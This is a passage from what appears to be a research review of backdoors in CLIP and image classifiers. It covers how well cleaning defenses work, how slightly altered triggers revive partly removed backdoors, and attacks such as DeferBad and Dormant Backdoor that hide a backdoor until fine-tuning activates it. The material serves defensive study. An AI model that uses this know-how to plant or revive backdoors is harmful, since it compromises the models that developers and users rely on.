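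Each altered trigger is the original plus a small fixed pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 5% of the full range, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. In one version of the test, the attacker can read the cleaned model's weights but not change them. In the other, the attacker has no access to that model and develops the pattern using other cleaned models.

The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet in per cent. "Access" means access to the cleaned model's weights.

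| Model and trigger | BadNet | Blended | SIG | TrojanVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, original trigger | 96.65 | 97.71 | 77.71 | 98.21 | 92.57 |
| Contrastive loss only, original trigger | 64.60 | 49.77 | 30.91 | 82.07 | 56.84 |
| Contrastive loss only, altered with access | 82.05 | 96.57 | 92.56 | 97.14 | 92.08 |
| Contrastive loss only, altered without access | 82.73 | 98.64 | 87.99 | 97.46 | 91.71 |
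| CleanCLIP, original trigger | 17.29 | 18.57 | 21.68 | 49.82 | 26.84 |
| CleanCLIP, altered with access | 57.76 | 89.61 | 87.04 | 87.43 | 80.46 |
| CleanCLIP, altered without access | 47.30 | 72.65 | 82.55 | 78.25 | 70.19 |

CleanCLIP still helped, since every altered trigger worked less often after it than after ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was largest for BadNet and only about five points for SIG.

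These figures don't show the most an attacker could achieve. After ordinary fine-tuning, the altered Blended trigger worked slightly more often when the attacker lacked access to the weights than when the attacker had it. An attacker with access could have used the same alteration, so the search with access evidently missed at least one that worked better.

After CleanCLIP, the original triggers in this test still worked on 17 to 50% of images, so in terms of the dog example, many photographs were probably close to the point where the model would choose "banana". The experiment shows that a partly removed backdoor is easy to revive, but it doesn't show what would happen if the original trigger worked only 0.1% of the time, a rate PAR and InverTune achieve for some triggers.

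The SIG results also suggest that the altered triggers do more than reactivate the old backdoor. The original SIG trigger worked on 77.71% of images before any cleaning, whereas the altered one worked on 87.04% after CleanCLIP. The added pattern may activate the backdoor more strongly than the original trigger did, or it may push images towards "banana" without any backdoor.

To reach the 70.19% average without access to the cleaned model's weights, the attacker still needs a copy of the backdoored model and has to clean it in a similar way to the defender. Someone who published the backdoored weights has that copy, but someone who only planted poisoned pairs on the web doesn't unless the developer later releases the model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the alterations carried over so well because ordinary fine-tuning and CleanCLIP are similar methods. The alterations might carry over less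 well to a model cleaned in a very different way.

### What the same alterations do to untampered models

Measuring how much of this success depends on a backdoor requires attacking a model that never had one. Zhu and colleagues did this for image classifiers. The table gives attack success rates in per cent when the attacker has access to the weights. The rates are averaged over all their attacks and, for the cleaned models, over all the cleaning methods.

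| Classifier and dataset | Number of classes | Never poisoned | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 85.00 | 93.92 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 68.80 | 85.15 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 53.33 | 67.14 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 39.76 | 71.04 |
| Average | | 61.72 | 79.31 |

In the paper's main classifier result, on CIFAR-10, the original triggers worked on an average of about 17% of images after cleaning, and the altered ones on 93.92%. But an untampered model treated in the same way reached 85%, only about nine points lower, so the 77-point rise can't all be credited to dormant backdoors.

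But cleaned models were more vulnerable in every row, and on Tiny ImageNet the gap was 31 points. The gap was smaller when the attacker could only query the model and see its scores, with averages of 41.37% for never-poisoned models and 53.40% for cleaned ones. So cleaning does seem to leave some trace of the backdoor in these classifiers. The averages probably overstate how much remains, because they include failed repairs. On CIFAR-10, the NC method left four of the seven backdoors exactly as strong as before.

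The paper also appears to contain a copying error, since the seven CIFAR-10 results for i-BAU with access to the weights are identical to those for FT-SAM without access. This hardly affects the averages, but it makes comparisons between individual cleaning methods less certain.

The main text of the paper doesn't include the same control for CLIP. The classifier results can't directly replace it, because the tests differ in two ways that could have opposite effects. A general weakness is less likely to lead to one particular label when there are more classes, and the rate for never-poisoned ResNet-18 models did fall as the number of classes rose. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the rate for an untampered CLIP might be lower still. But ImageNet pictures are also larger, which could raise the rate. At CLIP's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker can alter 49 times as many pixels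 as in a CIFAR-10 image, each by up to the same amount.

*InverTune* searched for triggers on an untampered CLIP model and found almost none that worked, which is reassuring on this point. But the search covered only two labels and favoured small masks, so an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly might find triggers that it missed.

Zhu and colleagues give another answer to the objection in their conference slides. They report that altered triggers activate a cleaned model in much the same way as the original trigger, while a universal perturbation built without the trigger activates it differently. An attacker also reaches a high success rate faster by starting from the original trigger, and the resulting perturbation withstands random noise better. According to AI Paper Reviewer, a site of machine-written summaries, these comparisons used models cleaned with i-BAU and FT-SAM, both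 methods for classifiers.

The speed advantage is stronger evidence than the similar activations. If the cleaned model had no trace of the backdoor, starting from the original trigger should help no more than starting from any other pattern. The activations would be similar in almost any network, because an altered trigger still contains nearly all of the original one.

One could do much to settle this question for CLIP by taking the altered triggers that work on cleaned models and trying them on OpenAI's original weights. If they failed there, the cleaned models would have to contain something that the original does not. If they worked nearly as well, most of the 80.46% would be an ordinary weakness of CLIP. The defender would then need training that makes the encoder resistant to small image changes in general, rather than fine-tuning on more clean pairs.

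In either case, a close variant of the trigger works on CLIP models after CleanCLIP. A company that offers such a model as a service might try to block the attack by adding random noise to every image it receives. Zhu and colleagues tested this defense on classifiers. On a model cleaned with FT-SAM, the strongest noise lowered the attack success rate from 87.29% to 74.57%. Accuracy was 70.12% with that noise, compared with 92.13% with the weakest. By these figures, the noise harms ordinary users at least as much as the attacker, although the paper describes its attack as limited against such noise.

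### Can later training bring a backdoor back?

A dormant backdoor might also return if someone trains the cleaned model further. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, a 2024 conference paper, calls a repair's resistance to this "post-purification robustness" and treats it as a separate property. It proposes a tuning method called Path-Aware Minimization, which makes extra updates along paths connecting the backdoored model and the model being repaired, to move the weights further from the backdoored model. The paper reports that this makes repairs more durable while keeping the attack success rate low and clean accuracy good.

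That remedy is consistent with what Wei and colleagues found in classifiers, where fine-tuning moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too soon. If fine-tuning leaves the weights just outside the region where the trigger works, the attack success rate can be very low, but a small change back toward that region could restore the backdoor.

One way to test for a dormant backdoor is to train the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples and see how quickly the backdoor returns. The result must be compared with that of an untampered model, since any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. Suppose an untampered CLIP needs 75 poisoned pairs before the trigger works on half the images. If the cleaned model needs only five, it has kept most of what it learned from the original poisoning. If it also needs about 75, the backdoor is gone as far as this test can detect.

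Existing CLIP experiments come close to this test but don't quite perform it. Verma et al. found that five poisoned pairs among 100,000 clean ones were enough to preserve a backdoor, but the model saw those pairs during the repair, not afterwards. Singh and colleagues did plant a backdoor again after PAR had removed it, but they used a full dose of poison, which teaches the trigger even to a model that has never had a backdoor. The backdoor's success rate was 95.6% after the first poisoning and 98.0% after the second, but these figures don't show whether the model relearned the trigger faster.

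Harmless training can revive a backdoor too, at least in image classifiers. Shin and Park (2024), in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors*, trained backdoors into classifiers and then trained the backdoors out. When they later fine-tuned the models on clean data, part of the backdoor often came back. They compare this to language models, in which later fine-tuning on general data often weakens safety training.

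Shin and Park turned this observation into an attack called DeferBad. The attacker hides the backdoor before releasing the model, so that the trigger has no effect at first. The features that respond to the trigger remain, but other parts of the network cancel them out. Fine-tuning the model on clean data disrupts this cancellation, and the trigger starts to work. They report that the attack worked on three network designs with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whether users retrained the whole network or only some layers.

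Under this kind of attack, even a defender who knew the exact trigger would measure an attack success rate near zero on receiving the model, and would have no reason to repair it. Clean fine-tuning, the basis of CleanCLIP, is also the step that activates the backdoor.

Li, Wang and colleagues presented a similar attack in 2026, called Dormant Backdoor. They designed it to work without knowing what data the user will fine-tune on, because they argue that earlier attacks of this type assume this knowledge and that the assumption is rarely realistic. The model behaves almost like a clean one until fine-tuning amplifies the backdoor. They use "dormant" for a backdoor the attacker hid on purpose, whereas Zhu and colleagues use it for what remains after a defender's repair. The two could look the same in the model's behavior, since the original trigger fails in both cases.

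Shin and Park tested only classifiers, so their results don't show that deferred backdoors work in CLIP. One result suggests that harmless training can undo a repair in CLIP even without a special attack. When Verma et al. cleaned models that they had pre-trained with the combined losses, the attack success rate sometimes fell and then rose again as fine-tuning continued, although the data contained no trigger. A defender who stopped at the low point would have a model that looked clean, but the next user's fine-tuning might raise the attack success rate again.

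Some backdoors don't survive when people combine models by merging their weights, but the BadMerging attack is designed to create ones that do. Abdelraheem and colleagues report that TBAR completely removed the BadMerging backdoor from merged models and kept almost all of their clean accuracy.

### Where in CLIP the backdoor lies

If a backdoor occupied a small, separate part of the model, a defender could remove that part and check that it was gone. Two lines of work on CLIP, one on weights and one on activations, suggest that backdoors are at least partly separable.

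Abdelraheem and colleagues state the idea for weights as a precise hypothesis. Let θ_pre be the original CLIP weights, τ_c the change that fine-tuning makes for ordinary images, and τ_t the change it makes for triggered ones. The numbers α_c and α_t set how much of each change to apply. The two are perfectly disentangled if the model's output satisfies

$$f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c+\alpha_t\tau_t)=\begin{cases}f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_c\tau_c) & \text{for ordinary images}\\ f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{for triggered images}\end{cases}$$

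Removing the backdoor means setting α_t to zero. For triggered images, the second line then becomes f(x; θ_pre), the output of OpenAI's original model. With perfect disentanglement, the cleaned model would therefore respond to a triggered photograph exactly as if it had never been poisoned. This is a much stronger result than a low attack success rate, which requires only that the model's answer isn't "banana".

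Real models satisfy the equation only approximately, but several results support it. Trigger vectors from a poisoned ImageNet model also removed the backdoors from models trained on CIFAR-100 with the same triggers and target label. All three attack success rates fell from above 99% to about 0.5% or less. TBAR also brought the attack success rate below 5% in two other kinds of encoder: ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. Using more triggered examples to estimate the vector brought no clear improvement. Abdelraheem and colleagues infer that identifying the backdoor precisely matters more than having a lot of data.

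An imprecise estimate leaves part of the backdoor in the weights. Suppose the backdoor's true change to the weights has length 1, and the estimated vector points 20 degrees away from it. The best multiple of the estimate cancels only the part that lies along its own direction. What remains has length

$$\sin 20^\circ\approx 0.34$$

A third of the change would remain in the model. This part is orthogonal to the estimated vector, so subtracting more of that vector can't remove it. It may be harmless, or it may allow an altered trigger to work. Abdelraheem and colleagues chose how much of the vector to subtract using attack success rate and clean accuracy, and their main experiments don't test altered triggers or relearning. When the backdoor is planted in one of OpenAI's models, one could also check directly how often the cleaned model and the original OpenAI model give a triggered image the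 same label.

*InverTune* found that its reconstructed triggers strongly changed activations in only a few layers, which were late in the ResNet-50 but in the first half of ViT-B/32. The backdoor evidently doesn't have one fixed place in CLIP, so a defender can't rely on replacing the final layers of every suspect model. The layers where activations change most also may not be where the model first detects the trigger, since earlier layers may pass on a faint signal that later ones amplify.

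InverTune's repair may not last, because it retunes only selected neurons and leaves in place any earlier layers that still respond to the trigger. DeferBad's hidden backdoors have a similar structure, in which one part of the network responds to the trigger and another corrects that response. Unlike DeferBad's correction, InverTune's was not designed to break, so the resemblance may be harmless. One could test this by fine-tuning a repaired model on ordinary data and then measuring the effect of the original trigger again.

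InverTune's resistance to altered triggers is also hard to predict from its scores. The repair trains on a reconstructed trigger that differs from the real one but still stops the real one, so it covers at least some variants. But when the model was tuned on a universal perturbation instead, the real Blended trigger still worked on most images. An attacker who alters the trigger after the repair is looking for a version that the repair similarly fails to stop.
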